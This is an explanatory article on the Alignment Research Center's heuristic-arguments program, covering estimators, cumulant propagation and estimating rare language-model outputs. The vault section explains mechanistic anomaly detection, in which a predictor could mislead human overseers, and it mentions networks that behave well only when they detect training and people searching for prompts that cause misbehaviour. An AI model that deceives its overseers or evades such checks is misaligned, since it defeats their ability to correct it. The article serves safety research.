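# ARC's heuristic arguments: estimating what a neural network does without proof or sampling

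## What is a heuristic argument, and why does ARC want one about a neural network?

A heuristic argument derives an estimate from the structure of a problem, and a further argument can overturn that estimate. Mathematicians and physicists often use such arguments to get a good idea of what an answer should be, and why, long before anyone has a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 to work on the safety of advanced AI, wants to turn this kind of reasoning into a formal procedure that a computer can carry out.

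ARC is interested in neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers (weights) inside a network until its outputs score well, and nobody designs the result. Engineers can run a network to see its outputs, but they mostly cannot work out from the weights what those outputs will be, or why. They therefore have little basis for predicting when a network that behaves well in training will stop doing so. ARC hopes that heuristic arguments can provide that basis.

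*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the problem, beginning with a number theory example from the mathematician Terence Tao.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. We can estimate how many such pairs there are up to a large number N with a heuristic argument. By the prime number theorem, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of the number two above it. The probability that both are prime is very hard to calculate, so we treat the two events as independent unless someone has pointed out a connection between them, and multiply their probabilities. This default is called the presumption of independence. For two quantities X and Y, it assumes that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E is the average value. Here it gives a probability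 of about 1/(ln N)², and therefore about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which supports the twin prime conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs.

The estimate can be off by chance. For example, it predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. It can also be off because two events that looked unrelated are related. This makes the argument defeasible, meaning open to revision when someone points out a new consideration.

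Several such considerations apply to twin primes. Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number and doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is divisible by 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but for x and x + 2 it is only 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16, the prime 7 a factor of 35/36, and larger primes have less and less effect. Together, the odd primes multiply the estimate by about 0.66, the twin prime constant, so the corrected estimate is 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 times the first guess. A long-standing conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood implies that no further correction matters for large N.

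For the pair x and x + 1, the first step again gives N/(ln N)², and infinitely many pairs with probability 1. This is badly wrong, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair of primes. The correction for the prime 2, which doubled the twin prime estimate, multiplies this one by zero. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the probabilities in such an argument cover only bad luck, not the risk that everyone has missed a connection.

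The twin prime conjecture still works as an example because it remained unproved in early December 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of other open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Mathematicians have known since 2014 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 246, but the conjecture requires a difference of 2. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* lists several reports from August and September 2026 that claim a smaller bound than 246. The lowest is 186, from a proof that OpenAI attributes to its model GPT-6 Astra. Proof-checking software confirmed the argument assuming a few outside results, but as of September 7 nobody had reported an independent check of the whole proof. According to a remark in *Coalescence of orbits, natural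 density of invariant sets and primes* (2026), nobody has even a lower bound on the number of twin primes that grows as fast as the heuristic estimate.

In *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions*, Gou, Wang and Xu (2026) follow up an earlier announcement by Lee and derive a formula for the number of prime pairs from two assumptions. One is the Riemann hypothesis, which is now a theorem. The other is the Ratios Conjecture, a still-open prediction about averages of certain quotients built from the Riemann zeta function. Their formula contains the same factors for 2, 3, 5 and the other primes, and so the same 1.32. If the Ratios Conjecture holds in the form they need, the heuristic argument gave the right answer.

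The heuristic argument about twin primes takes a page, but no one has found a proof in more than a century. The argument is easier to find because an estimate only has to account for the connections someone has noticed, while a proof has to rule out all the others. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of them. They give this figure little weight because, without a formal standard for heuristic arguments, an author can be too easily convinced.

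### From proof checker to heuristic estimator

Mathematics has such a standard for proofs. A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a candidate proof and returns "proved", "disproved", or no verdict if the proof is invalid. Christiano and colleagues propose a counterpart, the heuristic estimator, which ARC later calls G. It takes a set of heuristic arguments and either a statement or any mathematical expression with a numerical value, and returns a best guess.

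A verifier has nothing to report until it receives a valid proof, while an estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments, and revises it as arguments come in. The estimator takes a set of arguments because, unlike a valid proof, a single heuristic argument doesn't settle a claim. If Alice gives a reason to think the claim true and Bob gives a reason to think it false, the estimator has to weigh both. Given the twin prime argument, a good estimator would return a probability close to 1 and would revise it only if a further argument undermined one of the independence assumptions. It would also have to accept good arguments like this one without accepting spurious ones. Such an estimator remains hypothetical. The 2022 paper lists formal properties it should have, but its authors knew of no estimator with all of them.

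The same kind of argument works beyond prime numbers. Another of the paper's examples is SHA-256, a standard scrambling function used in computer security. The question is whether any 256-bit input makes all 256 output bits zero. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, far too many to try, but one can estimate the answer without running the function at all, by going through its operations one at a time and treating the inputs to each as independent. Under that assumption, every intermediate value is uniformly random, and so is the output. Each input then has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

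A neural network is also a long chain of simple operations, so the same treatment is possible in principle. But the designers of SHA-256 wanted a function with no usable pattern, whereas training produces patterns. A trained network is good at its task because its parts work together, so the default assumption that they are independent will often be wrong. Researchers therefore need to find arguments that show where and how that assumption fails.

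### Deduction and induction

A far easier way to learn what a network does on average is to run it on random inputs and average the results. This is called sampling, or the Monte Carlo method. ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses a small thought experiment to explain why ARC wants an alternative.

Suppose a circuit reads n bits, so it has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the only available argument about its structure suggests that its average output is 0. Suppose also that it outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, on the assumption that the hundred inputs are representative. The estimator ARC has in mind gives 100/2ⁿ, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ when n = 100. It counts the hundred outputs checked but keeps the default of 0 for the unchecked inputs, because there is no structural reason to think that the checked outputs bear on them.

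The sampler's answer is almost certainly closer to the truth. If the circuit gave 1 on 95% of its inputs or fewer, a hundred random inputs would all give 1 less than 1% of the time. ARC knows this but still wants the strange answer. If the circuit always outputs 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and the estimator may answer 1 only once it has that explanation. Sampling shows that there must be some reason for the pattern, but not what the reason is. An estimator that doesn't extrapolate from samples can reach the right answer only by finding the reason or checking nearly every input, so a right answer is a sign that its explanation is good.

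ARC calls estimates of this kind "mechanistic". A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's weights and never assumes that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. For example, one can describe the values in each layer by a bell-shaped distribution and calculate each layer's distribution from the previous layer's. ARC has no formal definition of the term. Its rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, but it concedes that this is not quite correct. The estimator in the thought experiment, for instance, runs the circuit a hundred times and still counts as mechanistic. ARC's researchers think their shared sense of the word is clear enough to guide their work. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for outsiders, because ARC's central conjecture uses the word and borderline cases depend on ARC's judgment.

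The estimator takes in an explanation, which ARC writes as π. This is a formal description of the network's structure. It may be as large as the network itself, and ARC does not expect people to be able to read it. ARC wants a complete account that only an algorithm needs to follow, whereas most interpretability research aims for a partial one that a person can understand.

### The diamond in the vault

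ARC came to heuristic arguments through a problem about honesty. Its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It operates the doors and other machinery, and it includes a network that predicts what the vault's camera will show if the machinery follows a given plan. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the video shows the diamond still in place at the end.

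Now suppose that some plan lets a thief take the diamond and tape a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted video still appears to show the diamond. But to predict that video correctly, the network may well have had to infer internally that the thief would swap the diamond for a photograph. That information is the latent knowledge, and the problem is to extract it.

Training the network to answer questions about the diamond, using cases in which people know the answer, might not solve this problem. The network would score equally well whether it reported what its internal state implies about the diamond or what a person would conclude from the video. These two approaches give different answers only when the video misleads people, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer.

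The report went through many possible solutions, most of which, as ARC notes in an overview of its research, it has since dropped. In late 2022 it settled on mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an input on which the usual good result comes about for an unusual reason. For the vault, the procedure would go like this:

1. Collect training cases in which people are confident that the diamond is safe. In these cases the network predicts, frame after frame, that the camera will show a diamond. That is the regularity to explain.
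2. Find a heuristic argument that leads an estimator to expect this regularity from the network's weights. If all goes well, the argument runs through whatever part of the network represents the diamond itself: the diamond stays where it is, and so it keeps appearing on camera.
3. When a new plan comes up and the predicted video again shows a diamond, ask whether the same argument accounts for this prediction too. One way to ask is to look for a portion of the argument that still explains the training cases but fails to explain the new one.
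4. If there is such a portion, the diamond is appearing on screen for a different reason. Flag the plan and do not carry it out.

In the photograph example, the part of the argument about the diamond staying in place explains all of the training cases but not the new video, so the check flags the plan. A plan that deals with a new kind of burglar might look far stranger and still pass, because the diamond appears on camera for the same reason as in training. The check doesn't require anyone to understand the network or even think of the photograph trick.

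The vault example also shows why ARC insists on deduction. A sampler that had seen a diamond in every training video would predict a diamond in the next one whatever the cause, so it could not distinguish the two cases. The procedure needs an estimator that bases its expectations on reasons. It also assumes that the regularity has a reason and that someone can find that reason. ARC calls the first assumption the "no-coincidence principle", and critics have strongly challenged both.

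The same check could apply to a network that behaves well in training only because it detects that it is in training. ARC compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes what a program does. Another intended use is safe distillation, in which a developer trains a fast network to imitate a slower system it trusts. The developer would then use an explanation of why the imitation succeeds in training to catch inputs on which the fast network produces its answer for a different reason. ARC has since added low probability estimation, the task of estimating how likely a network is to produce a disastrous output that is too rare to show up in tests.

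### The people behind the program

Christiano wrote the 2022 paper with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, both then at ARC. By April 2024 he had left to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Jacob Hilton led ARC in his absence. In 2025, under Hilton, ARC reorganized its research around the more concrete goal of beating sampling at estimating what networks output. Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, planning to spend most of the next six months on research, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research.

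## What rules should a heuristic estimator obey, and does any obey them?

It is easy to write a program that takes in arguments and returns a number, but its estimates may be inconsistent with each other. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a program that accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1, and 1/4 each would be sensible. The midpoint rule gives 1/2 each, for a total of 2.

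To exclude programs like this, the 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. Here G(X | π₁, …, πₙ) is the estimate of X given the arguments π₁ to πₙ.

1. Constants: for any fixed number c, G(c | π₁, …, πₙ) = c.
2. Linearity: for any numbers a and b, G(aX + bY | π₁, …, πₙ) = a·G(X | π₁, …, πₙ) + b·G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ).
3. Respect for proofs: if there is a proof that X ≥ 0, there is a matching argument π* such that G(X | π*, π₁, …, πₙ) ≥ 0, whatever the other arguments are.
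4. Indifference to irrelevant arguments: if π* has no bearing on X, then G(X | π*, π₁, …, πₙ) = G(X | π₁, …, πₙ).
5. Indifference to repetition and order: repeating or rearranging the arguments leaves the estimate unchanged.
6. Presumption of independence: if the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | π₁, …, πₙ) = G(X | π₁, …, πₙ) · G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ).

The midpoint rule breaks linearity. The fourth and sixth properties remain informal because the paper does not define "irrelevant" or "no reason to think". This gap is significant because the sixth property is the idea the project was meant to formalize. The third property is precise only once someone chooses a proof system, and the authors want an estimator that respects as many proofs as possible.

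The authors do not think these properties are enough to make an estimator reasonable, so they add a practical test. Given a formal version of a convincing heuristic argument, such as the one about twin primes, the estimator should produce an estimate close to the accepted value and stay there even if someone adds misleading arguments. An estimator could pass if a programmer wrote the accepted answers into it, so the authors planned to keep a large set of test cases private.

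### A true argument can make an estimate worse

The authors left out a rule one might expect, that each new valid argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth, or at least no further from it. They think even an ideal estimator would break this rule.

Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to favor either value. The estimate of A + B + C is 0. If someone proves that A = 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate's error has grown from 1 to 2, even though the argument was correct and the estimator handled it correctly.

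The error here is bad luck, but a dishonest arguer can cause one like it on purpose. In a long sum of +1s and −1s, they can calculate and present only terms that equal +1, which pushes the estimate far above the real total even though every statement is true. Choosing which true statements to present cannot make a valid proof reach a false conclusion.

Letting two sides argue against each other does not always help. The paper considers an infinite sum with a finite total, in which a third of the terms are positive and twice as large as the negative terms nearby, and all terms shrink slowly along the sequence. Two debaters take turns, each calculating one term that favors their side. The debater arguing for a high total has to go further along the sequence, where terms are smaller, but the terms shrink so slowly that the positive ones still outweigh the negative ones. The estimate therefore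 grows without limit.

Christiano and colleagues reply that an estimate can still be a reasonable belief when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead, and that the problem seems confined to badly behaved quantities like this sum. They concede that if it affected arbitrary quantities, it would cast doubt on the entire project. They need this reply to be right because the practical test above already requires an estimate to withstand hostile arguments.

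### A small circuit with a shared input

The 2022 paper proposes studying estimators on Boolean circuits, a simpler setting than number theory. A Boolean circuit combines bits through a fixed sequence of gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The task is to estimate how often the final output is 1 when the input bits are random.

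The paper's example circuit has three input bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and ends in an XOR gate fed by two AND gates that share an input. The circuit in this table has that form and matches the paper's values. The middle column comes from treating the two inputs of every gate as independent.

| Gate | Estimated probability of a 1 | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| p = z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| q = z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
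| r = z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| s = p AND q | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 3/8 |
| t = p AND r | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 3/8 |
| output = s XOR t | 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64 | 2/8 |

The estimates are exact until the last gate, where the estimate is about 47% but the correct answer is 25%. Gates s and t can output 1 only when p does, so they tend to output 1 together. Both output 1 on two of the eight possible inputs, or 25% of the time, whereas they would do so 14% of the time if they were independent. An XOR gate outputs 0 whenever its inputs agree, so the estimate is too high.

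A heuristic argument can fix this by supplying the probability that s and t are both 1, which is 2/8. The estimated output probability is then 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8, which is correct. A large circuit has far too many correlations to track them all, so an estimator needs advice about which ones matter and a sensible default for the rest.

### The 2022 estimator and its negative squares

ARC's attempt at such an estimator is called cumulant propagation. ARC describes it for arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply real numbers instead of combining bits. The inputs are independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

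The crudest version passes only averages through the circuit. At a multiplication gate it multiplies the averages of the two inputs, so it estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1. A better version also tracks covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together, and adds the covariance of the two inputs to the product of their averages. This gives the correct answer for z². The full version also tracks higher cumulants, statistics that measure departure from a Gaussian and can capture relationships among three or more quantities. An argument is a list of cumulants to track, and the estimator sets all the others to zero.

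This makes a "heuristic argument" a concrete object, and the estimator has every property on the list except respect for proofs. That exception is serious because cumulant propagation can return a negative estimate for the average of a square, even though it is easy to prove that the square of a real number is never negative.

For example, let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. The covariance of X and Z is not on the list, so the estimator sets it to 0. Now estimate the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² by multiplying it out:

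- X² + 4Y² + Z² contributes 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.
- −4XY − 4YZ contributes −3.6 − 3.6 = −7.2.
- 2XZ contributes 0.

The total is −1.2. The error comes from setting the covariance of X and Z to zero, because if both follow Y closely, they cannot be unrelated. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. Cumulant propagation can also return a "probability" below 0 or above 1 when a Boolean circuit is rewritten as an arithmetic one, and the authors believe this failure is closely connected to the negative estimates for squares.

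One obvious patch is to replace any negative estimate of a square with 0. The authors reject this because it discards everything the estimator has calculated and assumes that the uncalculated terms exactly cancel the calculated ones. A simple version also breaks linearity. In the example, the estimate for the square would be 0, but the estimates for its parts would still add up to −1.2.

Tracking every covariance would also prevent the failure in this example, but it would make the program slower. The same problem returns with higher cumulants, and the authors know of no way to fix it there without an exponential slowdown.

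*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an algorithm for Boolean circuits that satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs. The algorithm uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find estimates that meet all the constraints these two properties impose. But adding an uninformative argument can change its estimates, which the fourth property is meant to prevent. Cumulant propagation handles such arguments well but does not respect proofs.

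### An estimator should not predict its own errors

Neyman's result also suggests that linearity and respect for proofs are too weak, since an estimator can satisfy both and still behave unreasonably. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for another property to narrow the choice, starting from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

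The running example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a square root, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it averages 4.5, and the estimate for twenty digits is 90. The argument π₁₀₁ proves that the sixth decimal of √101 is 5, so the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

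The estimate ends up 12 lower than it began, but nothing available at the start indicated which way it would move. If something had, the first estimate should already have reflected it. An ideal probabilistic reasoner's best guess about its future estimate is therefore its present estimate.

A condition called iterated estimation puts this into a formula. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a smaller set drawn from it. Then, for every expression Y,

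G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G is the estimate based on all the arguments in Π. The outer G estimates the value of the inner G using only the arguments in Π′. In the example, an estimator given only π₁₀₁ outputs 90.5, so its estimate of what it will output after the next argument should also be 90.5.

The paper's other condition, error orthogonality, concerns errors that one could predict from a different estimate. For all expressions X and Y, and for any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

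G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The second is an estimate of some other quantity X, made from the same arguments or fewer. The formula requires the estimator to treat the two as uncorrelated. If they were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve it, which would mean the estimator had not made full use of the arguments in estimating Y.

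The condition that Π contains the other sets is essential. Let X be the sixth decimal of √101, let Π and Π₁ be empty, and let Π₂ contain π₁₀₁. The estimated error is 90.5 − 90 = 0.5, the estimate of X is 4.5, and their product is 2.25 instead of 0. New information may reveal an error in an estimate made without it, so this result is not a fault in the estimator.

Both conditions require the estimator to estimate its own output. One difficulty with this is that an estimator might satisfy them only because of a rule added for that purpose. For example, a programmer could add a rule that recognizes expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returns G(Y | Π′) instead. The estimator would then satisfy iterated estimation without being any better at combining arguments. The authors don't know whether such a trick would still work if the estimator also had to satisfy linearity and respect for proofs.

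The conditions are also hard to use in a search for G. Ideally, they would determine the answers to simple questions, but even the simplest equation they yield contains the code of G, which researchers are trying to find.

### Accuracy over many problems

To avoid these difficulties, the 2024 paper replaces the outer G with an ordinary average over many expressions. Choose a probability distribution D over expressions Y, and let X be a predictor, meaning some number that one can calculate from the expression. An estimator f is X-accurate if

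E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where E is the average over D. This means that adding any multiple of X to the estimate would not reduce its average squared error. When X = 1, the condition is that the estimates are right on average. An estimator is self-accurate if it meets the condition with its own output as X.

Suppose the expressions have the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, with c₁ and c₂ drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average and self-accurate. It is not c₁-accurate, because adding 2c₁ would eliminate its error.

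Accuracy also seems to give a way to combine arguments. If each argument gives its own estimate, linear regression finds the weighted sum of those estimates with the smallest average squared error. This sum is accurate with respect to each estimate and to itself. The authors tested this method on two problems.

The first was to find the average product of n jointly normal variables, which are Gaussian variables that may be correlated, each with mean 0. A multiplication gate in an arithmetic circuit raises the same difficulty. With four variables, the exact answer is

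Cov(Z₁,Z₂)·Cov(Z₃,Z₄) + Cov(Z₁,Z₃)·Cov(Z₂,Z₄) + Cov(Z₁,Z₄)·Cov(Z₂,Z₃),

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Twenty variables already give more than 650 million terms. A natural argument therefore adds up a well-chosen part of the sum, and some very large parts have enough structure to calculate quickly.

If two arguments each supply a partial sum, adding the sums counts any shared terms twice, so the regression depends on how many terms they share. Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared terms is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No efficient method is known for #P-hard problems. Their proof turns any logical formula of a standard type into two partial sums that share exactly one term for each way of making the formula true. A fast method for the regression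 would therefore also give a fast way to count the ways of making the formula true.

The result rules out only an efficient way to find the exact weighted sum, assuming that #P-hard problems have no fast solution. The authors conjecture, but do not prove, that no other efficient method of combining the estimates is accurate either. They give an approximately accurate algorithm that estimates the overlap by sampling, but it can take exponentially long when the partial sums are nearly identical. They leave open whether a better algorithm exists.

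The second problem was the permanent of a matrix. Calculating it means taking every way of choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying the entries in each choice, and adding up the products. The presumption of independence suggests three quick estimates. One comes from picking a random entry from each row and ignoring the rule about columns, another from picking a random entry from each column and ignoring the rule about rows, and the third from ignoring both rules.

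For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The row estimate is 10.5, the column estimate is 12, and the estimate that ignores both rules is 12.5. A natural way to combine these estimates is to multiply 12.5 by 10.5/12.5 to correct for rows and by 12/12.5 to correct for columns, which gives 10.08.

Accuracy rules out this sensible method. The method multiplies corrections together, while accuracy concerns what happens when one adds a multiple of a predictor. The authors know of no natural distribution of matrices over which the method is accurate. Linear regression gives an accurate combination over matrices with random Gaussian entries, but it subtracts a multiple of the third estimate, so it can return a negative estimate for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. The authors found no natural way to fix this while keeping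 the estimator accurate.

Because of these results, the authors gave up on accuracy as a substitute for the two earlier conditions. Their more basic objection is that accuracy depends on the distribution D, which seems arbitrary. Someone estimating a particular permanent has one matrix and a set of arguments about it, with no obvious population of matrices to average over. This objection would stand even if someone found a fast algorithm for the first problem.

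As of October 2024, ARC's researchers still thought that a good estimator should have unpredictable errors, but they had no satisfactory formula for this. Finding an estimator that combines arguments in a reasonable way was also still an open problem. By then, they were more interested in modeling the statistics of a neural network's internal values directly.

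## Can the weights reveal a network's average and rare outputs better than running it?

Modeling a network's internal values is most useful for rare outputs, because running the network reveals little about them. Suppose an AI system gives a disastrous output on one input in ten billion. A million random test inputs will almost certainly produce no disasters, and the same would be true if the rate were one in a billion billion. In general, N samples can show that an event is rare, but they can hardly distinguish between probabilities far below 1/N.

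*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives two reasons to care about outputs this rare. A deployed system may handle far more inputs than it saw in training, so even an output with a tiny probability can cause a disaster. The inputs may also change, for instance because someone searches for a prompt that makes the system misbehave, and an output that was rare in training can then become common. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), ARC hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior without a single example of it.

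### A first test on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested this kind of estimation on three small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. These models read a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, score every token in their vocabulary, and output the one with the highest score. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token when given random input. Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code, and drew the tokens independently of each other in every case.

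To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. For each model and kind of input, they then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ model runs, or 65,536, so plain sampling would rarely produce the chosen token.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. For example, suppose an output occurs exactly when a certain token appears in the input, which happens once in a million inputs. If we change the input distribution so that the token appears in one input in ten, the output becomes easy to observe. The token is now 100,000 times as common as before, so each observation counts for only 1/100,000. Multiplying 1/10 by 1/100,000 gives the correct probability of one in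 a million.

A good new distribution is hard to find. One method measured how much each possible input token raised the target's score and made the helpful tokens more common, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, favoring those that gave the target a high score, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values or scores and uses it to estimate the rare event's probability without having to find an input that triggers the event. The more complex version recorded the model's internal values just before the final step on each sampled input and split each record into two parts that were uncorrelated across the samples. It then treated the parts as independent, so any first part could occur with any second part. Recombining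 them turns n samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion. A sorting trick avoids checking these one by one. The simpler version fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Both versions of importance sampling beat the recombination method, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than using one well-chosen estimate for every token. The position-by-position search did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

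The scoring rule was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. It depends only on the ratio p/q, so the same proportional error counts equally for very rare and more common tokens. Many raw estimates were zero, which this rule can't score, so the researchers first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the other tokens' true probabilities. The results therefore describe calibrated estimates, and this calibration would be impossible in a real application where the true probabilities are unknown.

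Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation even though importance sampling performed better, because importance sampling fails when the triggering input is too hard to find. If a model computes the scrambling function SHA-256, for example, finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the presumption of independence still gives that output's probability. They also want to train models to have a lower estimated probability of disaster. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training. A method that could estimate the probability without finding bad inputs would offer a new way to train.

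*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and so returns zero. It also reports that the recombination method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts can still be related in other ways and language models' internal values contain extreme outliers. The paper instead splits the event into stages. If a tenth of inputs reach the first score level, a tenth of those reach the next, and so on for six levels, the probability is one in a million.

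### From one neuron to a whole network

The 2024 recombination method still starts from thousands of runs of the model, while cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced for arithmetic circuits in 2022, doesn't require running the model. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes that distribution. ARC has developed it for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate weight matrices with a fixed nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

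Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron first calculates its pre-activation, 3x₁ + 4x₂. This is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The average of ReLU over a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99. This calculation gives the exact average without running the neuron on any input.

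The next layer is harder to estimate. A second neuron with weights 4 and 3 also has an average output of 1.99. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU, its average output depends on how much that difference varies, and so on how closely the two outputs vary together.

| Method | Variance of the difference | Average output of the next neuron |
|---|---|---|
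| Treat the two neurons as independent | 17.0 | 1.65 |
| Include their covariance, assume the difference is Gaussian | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Exact calculation | 0.94 | 0.28 |

The two neurons have similar weights, so their outputs nearly cancel, and ignoring their covariance makes the estimate almost six times too high. Including it removes most of the error. The rest comes from assuming the difference is Gaussian. The difference is exactly 0 whenever both neurons are off, which happens about 45% of the time, and a Gaussian has no such spike. Tracking higher cumulants can improve the estimate further.

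In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of outputs instead of two. Such sums are usually much closer to Gaussian, so the higher cumulants have less effect. The full procedure works like this:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K. With K = 1 the method tracks mainly means, with K = 2 it adds covariances, and with K = 3 it adds relationships among three neurons.
2. Start with the cumulants of the input. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
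3. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no error of its own.
4. At each nonlinear function, approximate the function by a polynomial that fits well where the neuron's values are likely to fall. Use the polynomial to calculate the new cumulants up to order K, and ignore the rest.
5. After the last layer, return the estimated means.

The terms ignored in step 4 are typically small in a wide network, because the covariance between two different neurons is about 1/√n for width n. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. ARC's algorithm therefore uses a more accurate calculation for terms that include the same neuron more than once. For odd K, it also tracks one extra number that summarizes the next order. Without these two changes, the error stops falling as width increases.

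### Beating sampling on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method can need much less computation than sampling. Running an MLP of width n once takes about n² operations per layer. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to bring the mean squared error down to ε², so its total computation grows as n²/ε². The best version of cumulant propagation reaches the same error with computation that grows as n/ε², a factor of n less. It saves this factor by storing the higher cumulants in a compressed form.

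The theorem applies to networks with independent random Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and a polynomial as the nonlinear function. The target error ε must shrink at least as fast as 1/n as the network's width n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. A version without the compression takes as much computation as sampling and doesn't need ε to shrink. Wu and colleagues think both results extend to ReLU and other common nonlinear functions, but they have not proved this. The guarantee covers only the error averaged over random weights, so the method could do badly on a particular network.

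The proof treats depth as a constant, so it doesn't show how the error grows with depth. The researchers conjecture that the mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, tracking higher cumulants reduces the error quickly in a wide, shallow network, but much more slowly in a deep, narrow one. They don't know whether any mechanistic method, meaning one that deduces its estimate from the weights, can match sampling as depth grows without limit.

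The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with about 17 billion samples to establish the correct answers. At width 256, the compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers and K = 4, the highest order tested, they did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, which don't translate directly into time saved because minor operations take up most of the running time in ARC's current code.

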